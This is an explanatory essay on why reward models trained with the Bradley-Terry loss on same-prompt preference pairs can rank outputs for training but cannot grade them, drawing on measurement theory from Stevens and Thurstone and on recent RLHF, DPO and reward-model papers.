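# Why a reward model can rank outputs well enough to train on and still fail to grade them

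## What a reward model is and the two jobs its score is given

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and the output an AI system produced in reply, and returns one number, which should reflect how much people would prefer that output. The prompt may be a question to a chatbot, an article to summarise or a description of a picture. Developers build reward models because nobody has managed to write a rule that a computer could use to check whether one summary is clearer than another, or one poem better. People can compare two summaries and pick one, though, and a reward model trained on many thousands of such choices can score outputs that no person has seen.

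Training AI systems on scores of this kind is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers first tried the idea on control problems, then on summaries and instruction-following, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Researchers use a reward model's score for two jobs: to steer a system towards producing some outputs more often, and as a measure of how good an output or a whole system is. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) found reward models used for both jobs across the research on aligning language models with human preferences. They also criticized researchers for mostly using existing reward models without checking whether they were suited to either job.

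### Collecting the comparisons

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for one prompt, with the better one marked. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI gathered several summaries of each of a set of Reddit posts, some from their own models and some from the people who had written the posts. Paid labellers then read two summaries of a post and picked the better one. The team released about 65,000 of these comparisons. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) sped up the work by asking each labeller to rank four to nine outputs at a time. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

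In the InstructGPT work, labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so no reward model could have matched every label. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such labels as ground truth, because people make them under instructions and time pressure and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Lambert adds that the "chosen" output in a pair only has to beat the alternative. This matters a good deal for grading, because the label looks the same whether both answers are wrong or both are right.

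Most training also discards the strength of the preference. Some labelling screens offer an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers usually reduce the answer to A or B before training. Lambert reports that Meta kept the strength as an extra term when it trained Llama 2, but dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

Human comparisons are expensive, so developers increasingly ask another AI model to choose the better output. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes several projects that train on AI preferences alone or on a mixture of AI and human preferences. Each comparison still consists of a prompt, two outputs and a record of which output was preferred.

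### Turning comparisons into a score

To build the reward model, developers usually start from a language model that already reads text well and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that produces a single number. Call that number $r(x, y)$ for prompt $x$ and output $y$. What remains is to connect the number to the labellers' choices, and the usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a judge preferring output A to output B depends on the gap between their scores:

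$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When two outputs have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being picked. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5, $e^{-1.5}$ is about 0.22, and 1 divided by 1.22 is about 0.82. The model therefore predicts that a labeller will pick A about 82 times in 100.

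Training compares these predictions with what labellers did. For each pair, with $y_w$ as the winner and $y_l$ as the loser, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

If the labeller picked A in the example, the loss is about 0.20. If the labeller picked B, the loss is about 1.70, and training will push B's score up and A's down much harder than it would have pushed them the other way. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this process, repeated over tens of thousands of pairs, as logistic regression on reward differences. The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 100.5 would have fitted the labels just as well.

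The standard check on a finished reward model takes pairs from outside the training data and counts how often the chosen output has the higher score. Liu and colleagues call this the model's accuracy, and random guessing would get 50%. The InstructGPT reward models reached about 72% on comparisons by the labellers who had supplied their training data and about 70% on comparisons by other labellers, close to the rate at which labellers agreed with each other. The check tests only the order of the scores within each pair, not their size.

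### Steering a system with the score

The simplest use is best-of-N selection. The system generates N outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The generating system doesn't change. Rejection sampling also selects the highest-scoring outputs, but then trains the system to imitate them. Lambert says successful implementations have used 10 to 30 outputs per prompt, or more.

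Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains on the losers as well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it so that developers could train a language model on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model at all. The method keeps a frozen copy of the language model as a reference. For each output in a pair, it measures how much more probable the model in training makes that output than the reference does:

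$$s(x, y) = \beta \big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the frozen copy, and $\beta$ a setting that controls how strongly training holds the two together. Training then widens the gap in $s$ between winner and loser, by making this loss small:

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x, y_w) - s(x, y_l)\big)$$

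This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with $s$ in place of the reward model's score. Pairs that the model currently orders wrongly get the most weight. Lambert notes that training often makes both outputs less probable, but lowers the loser's probability further.

DPO was meant to do without a reward model, but it still needs pairs of outputs, and reward models came back as a way to make them. A developer who can't afford labellers can generate, say, sixteen outputs for each prompt, score them with a public reward model, and pair the highest-scoring output with the lowest. DPO receives only the two outputs and a label showing which scored higher, so its training data is the same whether the scores were 9 and 2 or 2.1 and 2.0.

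Reinforcement learning makes more use of the number. The system writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely, over and over, on outputs that the system produces as it changes. Both OpenAI teams subtracted a penalty from the score first:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

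The penalty grows as the system drifts from the version that training started with. Stiennon and colleagues used it partly because the reward model had learned from a limited range of summaries, and its scores could be wrong on text too different from them.

### Grading with the score

Grading means treating the score as a measure of how good an output is. A developer might average a new system's scores over a few hundred test prompts and report the average as progress. Ouyang and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they needed a good introductory text to put in front of requests to plain GPT-3, so that their comparison with it would be fair. Two of them spent an hour each writing candidates, and the team chose the one that earned GPT-3 the highest reward-model score. For their main results, however, they used human judges.

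"How good is it?" can mean at least four things:

- Is this output good enough?
- Is it better than an output for another prompt?
- Is system A better than system B?
- By how much?

Deciding whether an output is good enough requires a threshold, and a judge can rank candidates perfectly without knowing whether any of them meets it. Someone can lift three suitcases and correctly rank them by weight, but the ranking would be the same whether all three were under the airline's 23-kilogram limit or all three were over it. Best-of-N selection has the same problem because it always returns the top-ranked answer, even when every answer in the batch is wrong.

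The OpenAI teams asked people threshold questions directly. InstructGPT's labellers marked whether an output failed to follow the instruction or contained made-up facts. Labellers in the summarisation study rated summaries from 1 to 7 and gave full marks to 45% of the best model's summaries and 23% of those written by the Reddit users, figures that rankings alone could not have produced.

A developer who wants the best outputs from a whole collection has to compare outputs across prompts. Lambert gives an invented table of scores for five prompts with four outputs each. Taking the top output for each prompt gives scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the five highest scores in the whole table gives a different set, with two outputs from the third prompt and none from the fifth, whose best output scored only 0.6. The answers to the fifth prompt may really have been worse, but the labellers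 whose judgments train a reward model compare answers to the same prompt and are not asked, for example, whether a good poem is better than a good tax explanation.

Two systems can be compared without judging whether either is good, by giving both the same prompts and counting how often each one's output is preferred. In one such comparison, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. Comparing average reward scores is cheaper than paying labellers, but it can give a different result from counting wins. If system A scores 0.1 higher than system B on two prompts and 1.0 lower on a third, it wins two of the three comparisons but has the lower average.

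It is even harder to tell how much better one system is than another. An 85% win rate measures how often labellers preferred one system, but is weak evidence of how strongly they preferred it. A system could win nearly every comparison if its answers matched its rival's except for one corrected spelling mistake. Another could win only 60% of comparisons and be the one worth having, if its wins were on medical questions where the rival's answers were dangerous. A reward model does put a number on each gap, and under the Bradley-Terry model, gaps of 1.5 and 0.5 correspond to preference rates of about 82% and 62%. Treating the first gap as three times as much improvement as the second requires a further assumption.

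In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested nine public reward models on both jobs in image inpainting, which means filling in a missing part of a picture. They found that most of the models gave scores usable for building training data, including some whose scores were unreliable for judging whether the training had worked.

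## Mathematical analysis: what pairwise comparisons fix about a score

Preference pairs carry information about only some properties of a score, and collecting more pairs of the same kind reveals nothing about the rest. Psychologists worked out many of the reasons decades before reward models existed, while trying to assign numbers to loudness, handwriting and opinions.

### Scales and the transformations they allow

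In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation could be measured. After seven years of debate its members still disagreed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, attributed this to the word "measurement" covering several different things. He proposed distinguishing them by which rules for replacing all the numbers on a scale leave it equally useful for its original purpose. The numbers carry less information when more rules meet this condition.

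| Scale | Changes that leave it intact | Stevens's example | A statistic it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabelling that keeps different things different | Numbers on football players | Most common class |
| Ordinal | Any change that preserves order | Hardness of minerals | Median |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding any constant | Celsius and Fahrenheit | Mean |
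| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |

The zero of an interval scale is a convention, so 30 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 15. But the step from 15 to 30 degrees is three times the step from 30 to 35, and this ratio stays the same when the temperatures are converted to Fahrenheit. On an ordinal scale, even comparing the sizes of steps has no meaning.

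Two sets of scores can rank every output the same way and still disagree about which system has the higher average. Suppose system A's two outputs score 0 and 9, and system B's both score 4. A has the higher mean, 4.5 against 4. Taking square roots keeps all the outputs in the same order, but A's scores become 0 and 3 and B's both become 2, so B now has the higher mean, 2 against 1.5. If only the order of the scores has meaning, neither comparison is more correct than the other.

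Stevens thought that, strictly speaking, nobody should compute means on an ordinal scale, but he conceded that people routinely did so and that "in numerous instances it leads to fruitful results". The error in such a mean depends on how unequal the scale's steps are. Many statisticians disliked even this mild version of the rule. Velleman and Wilkinson objected in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993) that designers of statistical software had revived Stevens's categories without answering the original criticisms or considering later work in data analysis. Suppes and Zinnes complain in *Basic Measurement Theory* of "bewildering and conflicting catechisms" about which operations a student may perform.

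That dispute is about whether a scale's type should forbid a calculation. A weaker principle, which doesn't depend on Stevens's prohibitions, is enough for reward models. If changed scores would fit all the evidence as well as the originals but reverse a conclusion, the evidence doesn't support that conclusion.

### From choices to distances

Two decades before Stevens's paper, Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) showed how to get distances from choices. The method relies on people's inconsistency. Someone who looks at the same handwriting specimen several times will sometimes find it a little better than at other times. Thurstone spaced his scale so that these impressions form a bell curve. The centre of the curve is the specimen's scale value, and he called its width the discriminal dispersion. A person comparing two specimens picks whichever seems better at that moment.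 When the curves overlap, the specimen with the lower scale value sometimes wins, and it wins more often the closer the centres are.

The law turns this around and works out the distance from the proportion of wins:

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the scale values, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ the dispersions, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two impressions. The term $x_{12}$ is the proportion of wins converted into standard deviations of a normal curve: zero if the first specimen wins half the time, about 0.92 if it wins 82% of the time. In the simplest version, which Thurstone numbered Case V, the impressions are uncorrelated and all the dispersions are equal. Taking the common dispersion as the unit then gives

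$$S_1 - S_2 = 1.4142\,x_{12}$$

so a specimen that wins 82% of the time lies about 1.29 units above its rival. Only distances appear in the formula. To get a scale value for each specimen, Thurstone picked one of them and called it zero, noting that the origin was arbitrary.

Equal dispersions are a substantial assumption. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone worked through a case in which judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time. Each specimen's dispersion is 1.5 times that of the one before, so the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B, even though the percentages are the same. He later gave a criterion for deciding whether a set of data justified Case V, as he explains in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*.

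The Bradley-Terry model keeps Thurstone's equal dispersions but changes the shape of the noise. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive both models by assuming that each annotator judges an output by its true value plus a personal bias. If the difference between two biases follows a normal curve, the result is Thurstone's model. If each bias follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the difference follows a logistic curve and the result is Bradley-Terry.

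Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's Case V give similar distances for close contests but not for lopsided ones. The score gap for a 99% win rate is 4.2 times the gap for a 75% win rate under Bradley-Terry, but 3.4 times under Case V. Any meaning read into large gaps therefore depends on the choice of curve, which, according to Sun and colleagues, the field made for empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

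### The constant that cancels

Both models use only differences between scores. In reward modelling, the two outputs in a pair nearly always answer the same prompt, so any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels out in those pairs.

Start with any reward model $r(x, y)$. Choose any function $c(x)$ of the prompt alone and build a second reward model by adding it:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$$

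For a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the new gap is

$$r'(x, y_w) - r'(x, y_l) = \big(r(x, y_w) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x, y_l) + c(x)\big)$$

The two copies of $c(x)$ cancel, which leaves

$$r'(x, y_w) - r'(x, y_l) = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$$

The training loss depends only on these gaps, so it is the same for $r'$ as for $r$ on every pair. The added term, the prompt offset, could be the number of words in the prompt or a random number drawn separately for each prompt, and no number of same-prompt comparisons would rule it out.

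Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a tax question 2.0 and 0.5, and two poems written for another prompt −1.0 and −2.0. It predicts that labellers will prefer the first answer 82% of the time and the first poem 73% of the time. Adding 10 to both poems' scores leaves these predictions unchanged. But a developer who keeps every output scoring above zero would keep only the tax answers before the change and all four outputs after it. The usual accuracy check on held-out pairs wouldn't detect the change, because it also compares outputs for the same prompt.

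Other changes to the score do affect the loss. Doubling every score would raise the predicted 82% to 95%, which would not match the labels. Adding a bonus for length would change the gap between two outputs whenever their lengths differed.

### Which outputs the comparisons connect

The comparisons form a network, with a dot for every output and its prompt, and a line between any two outputs that labellers have compared. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that if the network is connected, and if scores fitting the choice probabilities exist, those scores are unique up to a single added constant. Once one output's score is fixed, every other score can be found by adding up the score differences along the lines.

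When the network consists of separate pieces, each piece has its own constant. Similarly, surveyors who perfectly measured height differences within each of several islands, but never between islands, would not know which island had the highest mountain.

Ordinary preference data has at least one island per prompt. If labellers rank four outputs for each of 10,000 prompts, there are 40,000 scores to find. Each ranking gives three independent gaps between scores, or 30,000 in all, which leaves 10,000 constants free, one per prompt. A prompt can also have several islands. If labellers compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the pairs, nothing links the two pairs even though all four outputs answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues note that in typical reward-model data each output appears in only one comparison, so each island is a single pair.

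In the network for Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots, the dots are the chatbots themselves. Sun and colleagues cite 130 chatbots with more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. The votes come from thousands of different prompts, but every vote compares two of the same 130 chatbots, so their scores share one constant. The same formula therefore gives a usable ranking of the chatbots, but it doesn't put individual answers on a common scale.

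The Bradley-Terry model doesn't require the two outputs to share a prompt. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a neural network trained on comparisons, which in their setting can be between prompts, will recover the true reward up to one additive constant. Without comparisons between prompts, there is a separate unknown constant for each prompt. In principle, a single comparison linking two unconnected groups of prompts removes one of these constants, but such a weak link isn't much use in practice. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, warn that Bradley-Terry estimates can become unstable when the comparison network is sparse or poorly connected. Even a dense comparison network spanning all prompts would leave one constant unknown, and a threshold for "good enough" needs that constant too.

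In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) reach matching results in a more general setting. They call a reward function partially identifiable when several candidates would fit even unlimited data equally well. Their agents move through an environment and collect reward at each step, and an expert compares whole courses of behaviour, including ones that begin in different states. If the expert's errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula, these comparisons fix the total reward of every course of behaviour, apart from one constant shared by all starting states. If the expert could compare only behaviours with the same starting state, each starting state would have its own unknown constant. A chatbot's starting state is the prompt, so this separate constant is the prompt offset.

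They also consider an expert who can compare any fragment of behaviour with an empty one, which has a total reward of zero by definition. Comparisons with this known value fix the last constant too. A labeller choosing between two chatbot answers doesn't usually have an option with a known reward.

### Gaps within a prompt

If the noise model is right, the gap between two outputs' scores on the same prompt is meaningful in size as well as direction. Scores trained on preferences can therefore carry more than ordinal information, though people often describe them as merely ordinal because each label records only which output won.

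Suppose labellers compare three summaries of one article many times. They prefer A to B 55% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these rates imply a score gap of 0.20 between A and B and 2.20 between B and C. Adding the gaps gives 2.40 between A and C, which predicts that labellers will prefer A to C about 92% of the time. If they do, the scores have passed a test that arbitrary numbers in the same order would have failed.

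Labellers who never made a mistake would choose A over B and B over C every time, and nobody could tell from their choices which gap was larger. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that noiseless comparisons contain information only about the order of rewards, while comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise also contain information about their size. They stress that the result depends on the exact form of the noise and on having enough data to know each pair's choice probability exactly.

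So the scores for a single prompt form an interval scale under the model. What sets the unit is the labellers' consistency. Sun and colleagues describe an annotator's ability with a number $\beta$ that multiplies the difference in quality. Writing $q$ for quality,

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(q_A - q_B)\big)$$

At $\beta = 0$ the annotator chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the annotator approaches perfect accuracy. A reward model fitted to these choices learns the product $\beta(q_A - q_B)$, but the labels alone are not enough to separate $\beta$ from $q_A - q_B$. Thurstone approached the same fact differently in *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, where he wrote that the natural unit for psychological measurement was the dispersion of one of the stimuli.

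People can judge answers to some prompts more consistently than answers to others. Suppose two answers to a simple factual question differ in quality by 2 units, and so do two long legal arguments. With $\beta = 1$ for the factual question, labellers choose the better answer 88% of the time and the reward gap is 2. If the legal arguments are so hard to assess that $\beta = 0.25$, labellers choose the better one 62% of the time and the reward gap is 0.5, although the difference in quality is the same. A developer who used the largest reward gaps to find the largest improvements would therefore tend to find the ones that are easiest for labellers to recognise.

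Xing calls these two kinds of difficulty "hard because close" and "hard because hidden", and gives an example of how much consistency can vary. In an existing dataset, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gap was known. The slope relating true gap to choice ranged from 0.45 for the least sensitive participant to 2.70 for the most sensitive. Response times contained some of the information missing from the choices, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. Judging angles is very different from judging essays, and a sixfold spread between people doesn't establish a sixfold spread between prompts, but it is a reason not to assume that $\beta$ is uniform.

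Real training data also falls far short of the ideal, in which labellers judge each pair many times. With one label per pair, the observed win rate is always 0% or 100%, which doesn't show how far apart the two scores should be. The reward model has to estimate that gap from other pairs with similar features. Sun and colleagues compare this with predicting a sports team's strength from its players and budget before its first match. Their bound on the error in a gap contains the factor $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is a choice probability. That factor is 4 when $p$ is 50% and about 100 when $p$ is 99%, so the largest gaps are also the least certain.

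### When no score fits the choices

The interval reading requires a set of scores that reproduces the choice probabilities. By Xing's theorem, such scores exist exactly when the log odds of the win rates, $\log(p/(1-p))$, sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each log odds is the gap between two outputs' scores, and the gaps around a loop must cancel because the loop ends at the score where it began.

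If labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time, the log odds around the loop are 0.41 each and sum to 1.22. No scores can produce that, because score differences around a loop sum to zero. People can have good reasons for such cyclic preferences. For instance, A may be more accurate than B, B clearer than C and C shorter than A, with each comparison drawing attention to a different quality. The log odds can also fail to sum to zero when the majorities are consistent. Had labellers in the summary example preferred A to C 75% of the time instead of 92%, they would still have put A first and C last, but the log odds for A over B and B over C would not have added up to the log odds for A over C.

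Xing tested the condition on 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes covering 74 pairs of chatbots. Cyclic patterns accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds. Chance alone would have produced about 2.5%, and a result as large as 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The test therefore rejects the idea that any single score per chatbot generated the votes, but the misfit is small enough that a ranking of chatbots loses little by ignoring it. The result weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. The votes also mix many prompts and many voters, which can create cycles even if each voter is consistent.

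When labellers' attention is uneven, fitting the wrong noise model can distort the ranking as well as the unit. Xing gives an example with three outputs, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Labellers prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, perhaps because C's flaw is easier to notice beside B than beside A. The majority prefers the better output in every pair, yet the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B above A, because the strong preference for B over C raises B's score and the weak preference for A over C holds A's down.

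Unlike this kind of failure, a consistent preference for surface features doesn't show up in the data. Suppose labellers give a fixed amount of extra credit to a familiar format or a concise answer. The credit behaves like part of each output's score, so the log-odds still sum to zero around every loop of comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. The fitted score is quality plus this credit, and it ranks the worse of two outputs higher whenever that output's advantage in credit exceeds its deficit in quality. Unlike a prompt offset, this error differs between outputs for the same prompt, so it can harm best-of-N selection as well as grading.

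Xing also proves that larger datasets can't solve this on their own, because for any proposed set of true rewards, some combination of attention and default liking explains the observed choices exactly. When each prompt has only one pair, there are no loops within a prompt to check, and two scores can always reproduce the one win rate, whatever caused it.

### Does a shared network remove the offset?

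A reasonable objection to counting free constants is that a reward model is one neural network, not a table with a separate entry for every output. It uses the same weights for tax questions and poems, so it can't easily add 10 to every poem's score while leaving other scores alone, and nothing in training pushes it to. If it has learned from thousands of prompts that factual errors make an answer less likely to be preferred, it will presumably give low scores to both answers when both are full of errors, as a grader should.

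A simplified reward model shows how far this goes. Let the score be a weighted sum of two groups of features:

$$r(x, y) = w \cdot \phi(x, y) + v \cdot \psi(x)$$

The features in $\phi$, such as length or number of errors, depend on the output, while those in $\psi$ depend only on the prompt. The second term cancels in any same-prompt comparison, so the loss doesn't depend on the weights $v$, and they keep their initial values unless some other part of the training procedure changes them. Comparisons do shape the weights $w$, which apply to every prompt. If each factual error lowers the score by one point, it does so on every prompt, and an answer with five errors will tend to score below an answer with none, even when they answer different questions.

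The same mechanism can produce misleading scores. If longer answers usually win, $w$ will include a bonus for length, and a perfect one-word reply to "What is the capital of France?" may then score lower than a rambling essay on another topic. The bonus may have been a fair guide between two answers to the same prompt, because the longer of two essays was often better, but across prompts it mostly reflects the kind of question asked.

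In a real network the two groups of features aren't separate, so training on differences between outputs can also shift the prompt-only part. Where it ends up depends on inductive bias, which is everything about the learner, other than the data, that makes it settle on one solution among the many that fit. For a reward model this includes the language model it was built from, its initial weights and the details of training. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about rewards learned in one environment and used in another. If the two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward in the second will depend mostly on inductive bias, with no theoretical guarantee.

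The comparisons therefore don't determine the prompt offsets, but that doesn't make the offsets random. They may reflect how good a batch of answers is, the topic, or the usual length of a reply. High accuracy on same-prompt pairs is compatible with all of these, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as human ratings of outputs across prompts.

### Scoring an output alone doesn't supply an anchor

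Some researchers treat a reward model's score as an absolute grade because the model scores one output at a time. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) study reward models that judge how well a generated image suits its prompt. They distinguish pointwise models, which score one image at a time, from pairwise models, which need a second image for comparison. They write that pointwise models provide "absolute quality assessments suitable for thresholding, filtering, and reference-free RL".

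Su and colleagues use the standard Bradley-Terry loss to train a pointwise model, which reads one image and returns one score. A pointwise model is more convenient because a developer can score an image without finding another to compare it with. However, the loss constrains only the differences between scores. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt would leave the loss unchanged and would change which images passed a threshold. The dataset they used, ImageRewardDB, also contains absolute human ratings, which might have supplied a reference point. They discarded these ratings so that the data would match the Bradley-Terry formulation.

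Reward models for images often learn to favour attractive pictures regardless of whether they match the prompt. Su and colleagues' main proposal is to add pairs that match one image with a correct and an incorrect caption. The image's beauty is the same on both sides, so it cancels, as the prompt does in ordinary pairs. Adding these pairs raised average accuracy on tests of visual understanding from 78.4% to 85.3%, with no loss of accuracy on human preferences. However, the new pairs leave a constant undetermined in the scores for each image. They also didn't connect the ImageRewardDB prompts to one another, because they came from other datasets with their own pictures and captions.

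In another experiment, they asked a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, "Is this a good image of:" followed by the prompt, and used the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. They then fine-tuned the model on the difference between the two probabilities in each pair. Because the loss depended only on this difference, it did nothing to preserve any meaning that 50% had as a pass mark before training. Scores of 0.9 and 0.7 give the same loss as scores of 0.4 and 0.2, although with a pass mark of 50% both images pass in the first case and both fail in the second.

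*Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes a pointwise judge with a stated reference point. During reinforcement learning, a vision-language model scores each image from 0 to 10 under instructions not to compare it with any other. The instructions define 0 as a complete failure, 4 or 5 as partly satisfied with obvious errors, 6 as a "normal pass", and 9 or 10 as exceptionally accurate. The judge might still apply this standard unevenly, passing a sloppy portrait and failing a better landscape. Researchers could find that out by asking people which images deserve to pass. They couldn't check a 6 from a Bradley-Terry reward model this way, because that score has no defined meaning.

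## Mathematical analysis: which uses of a score survive the missing information

Comparisons within prompts leave an unknown constant in each prompt's scores. The unit for the gaps between scores also depends on how consistently labellers could judge that prompt's outputs. Some calculations don't require knowing either the constant or the unit. We can test whether a calculation is one of these by changing the scores in a way that the evidence about quality can't rule out and checking whether the result stays the same.

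Two systems answering two prompts are enough to show the differences:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 2.1 | −3.0 | −0.45 |
| System 2 | 0.4 | −1.0 | −0.30 |

System 2's mean is 0.15 higher. If a developer accepts every output that scores above zero, both answers to prompt A pass and both answers to prompt B fail.

Adding 5 to both of prompt B's scores raises them to 2.0 and 4.0, so all four answers pass. Same-prompt comparisons cannot reveal this prompt offset. Each system answered prompt B once, so both means rise by the same amount, to 2.05 and 2.20, and system 2 is still ahead by 0.15.

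Halving prompt B's original scores does the reverse. They become −1.5 and −0.5, so both answers still fail, but the means become 0.30 and −0.05, which puts system 1 ahead by 0.35. Halving also lowers the predicted rate at which labellers pick the better answer to prompt B from 88% to 73%, but a lower rate may only mean that the answers are harder to judge. Which system has the higher average can therefore depend on how easy each prompt was to label.

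### Choosing among answers to one prompt

Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores. If a prompt's scores are replaced with other numbers in the same order, the same outputs still come first and last, so a developer who pairs the best output with the worst to make DPO training data gets the same pair. The change must be strictly increasing, because a change such as rounding scores to whole numbers can create ties. The unit of the scores also matters if the developer discards pairs whose gap is below some minimum, since halving a prompt's scores could remove its pair from the data.

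Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* that a reward model can help select outputs without a fixed score for what counts as good. They trained one with the Bradley-Terry loss on 103,000 pairs of reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its final answer. Every trace had reached the correct answer, so training never compared a right answer with a wrong one. The labels recorded only which trace in each pair was better organised and more efficient. The team then had Qwen3-8B, an open language model, write 16 traces for each problem in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Keeping the trace with the highest score raised accuracy to 64.0%, from 44.7% with one trace.

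Developers can also train a system on the order alone. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a language model so that a single output imitates the best of N. It replaces each reward with the probability that a random output from the original model would score lower, and this probability stays the same under any strictly increasing change to the rewards. *InfAlign* (2024) similarly sorts the scores of several outputs for a prompt and uses each output's position as its reward. The developer then chooses a function that spaces out the positions to suit how people will use the system, so the spacing no longer depends on how the labellers behaved. If users will see the best of four outputs, plain positions work less well than a function that rises steeply near the top.

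Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to optimise responses only has to match the true reward up to a monotonic (order-preserving) transformation. This is right for selecting among responses, but ordinary reinforcement learning also uses how far apart the scores are.

### Reinforcement learning without normalisation

Policy-gradient methods, the usual family of algorithms for this training, sample outputs and make each one more or less probable in proportion to its reward. Writing $J$ for the average reward on prompt $x$, the direction of the update is

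$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

where $\nabla$ means the rate of change with respect to the system's weights. Adding an offset $c(x)$ to the reward adds this term:

$$c(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = c(x)\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = c(x)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible outputs sum to 1, so the system can't raise them all at once. Adding the same bonus to every output's score therefore doesn't change the probabilities.

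The cancellation holds on average over many samples, but in a single sample, an output with a reward of 100 gets a large push upwards even if every alternative would have earned 101. Developers reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that subtracting the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

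The unit of the score doesn't cancel out of the update, so doubling one prompt's scores doubles that prompt's contribution to it. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant multiplies their variance by the constant's square but doesn't change ranking accuracy. They link that variance to the speed of training.

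The same division appears in where training ends up. OpenAI's teams subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and for that objective the best possible system has an exact formula, which Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO:

$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y \mid x) = \frac{w(y)}{\sum_{y'} w(y')}, \qquad w(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Each output's weight $w$ is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Dividing each weight by the total gives probabilities that sum to 1. Adding an offset $c(x)$ to every reward multiplies each weight and the total by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so the factor cancels and the probabilities stay the same.

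If the starting model gives prompt B's two answers equal probability and $\beta$ is 1, the best system produces the better answer 88% of the time. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change this. Halving the scores lowers it to 73%, as would doubling $\beta$. Since developers normally use one $\beta$ for all prompts, score units that differ between prompts make the system move further from the starting model on prompts where labellers were consistent than on prompts where they struggled.

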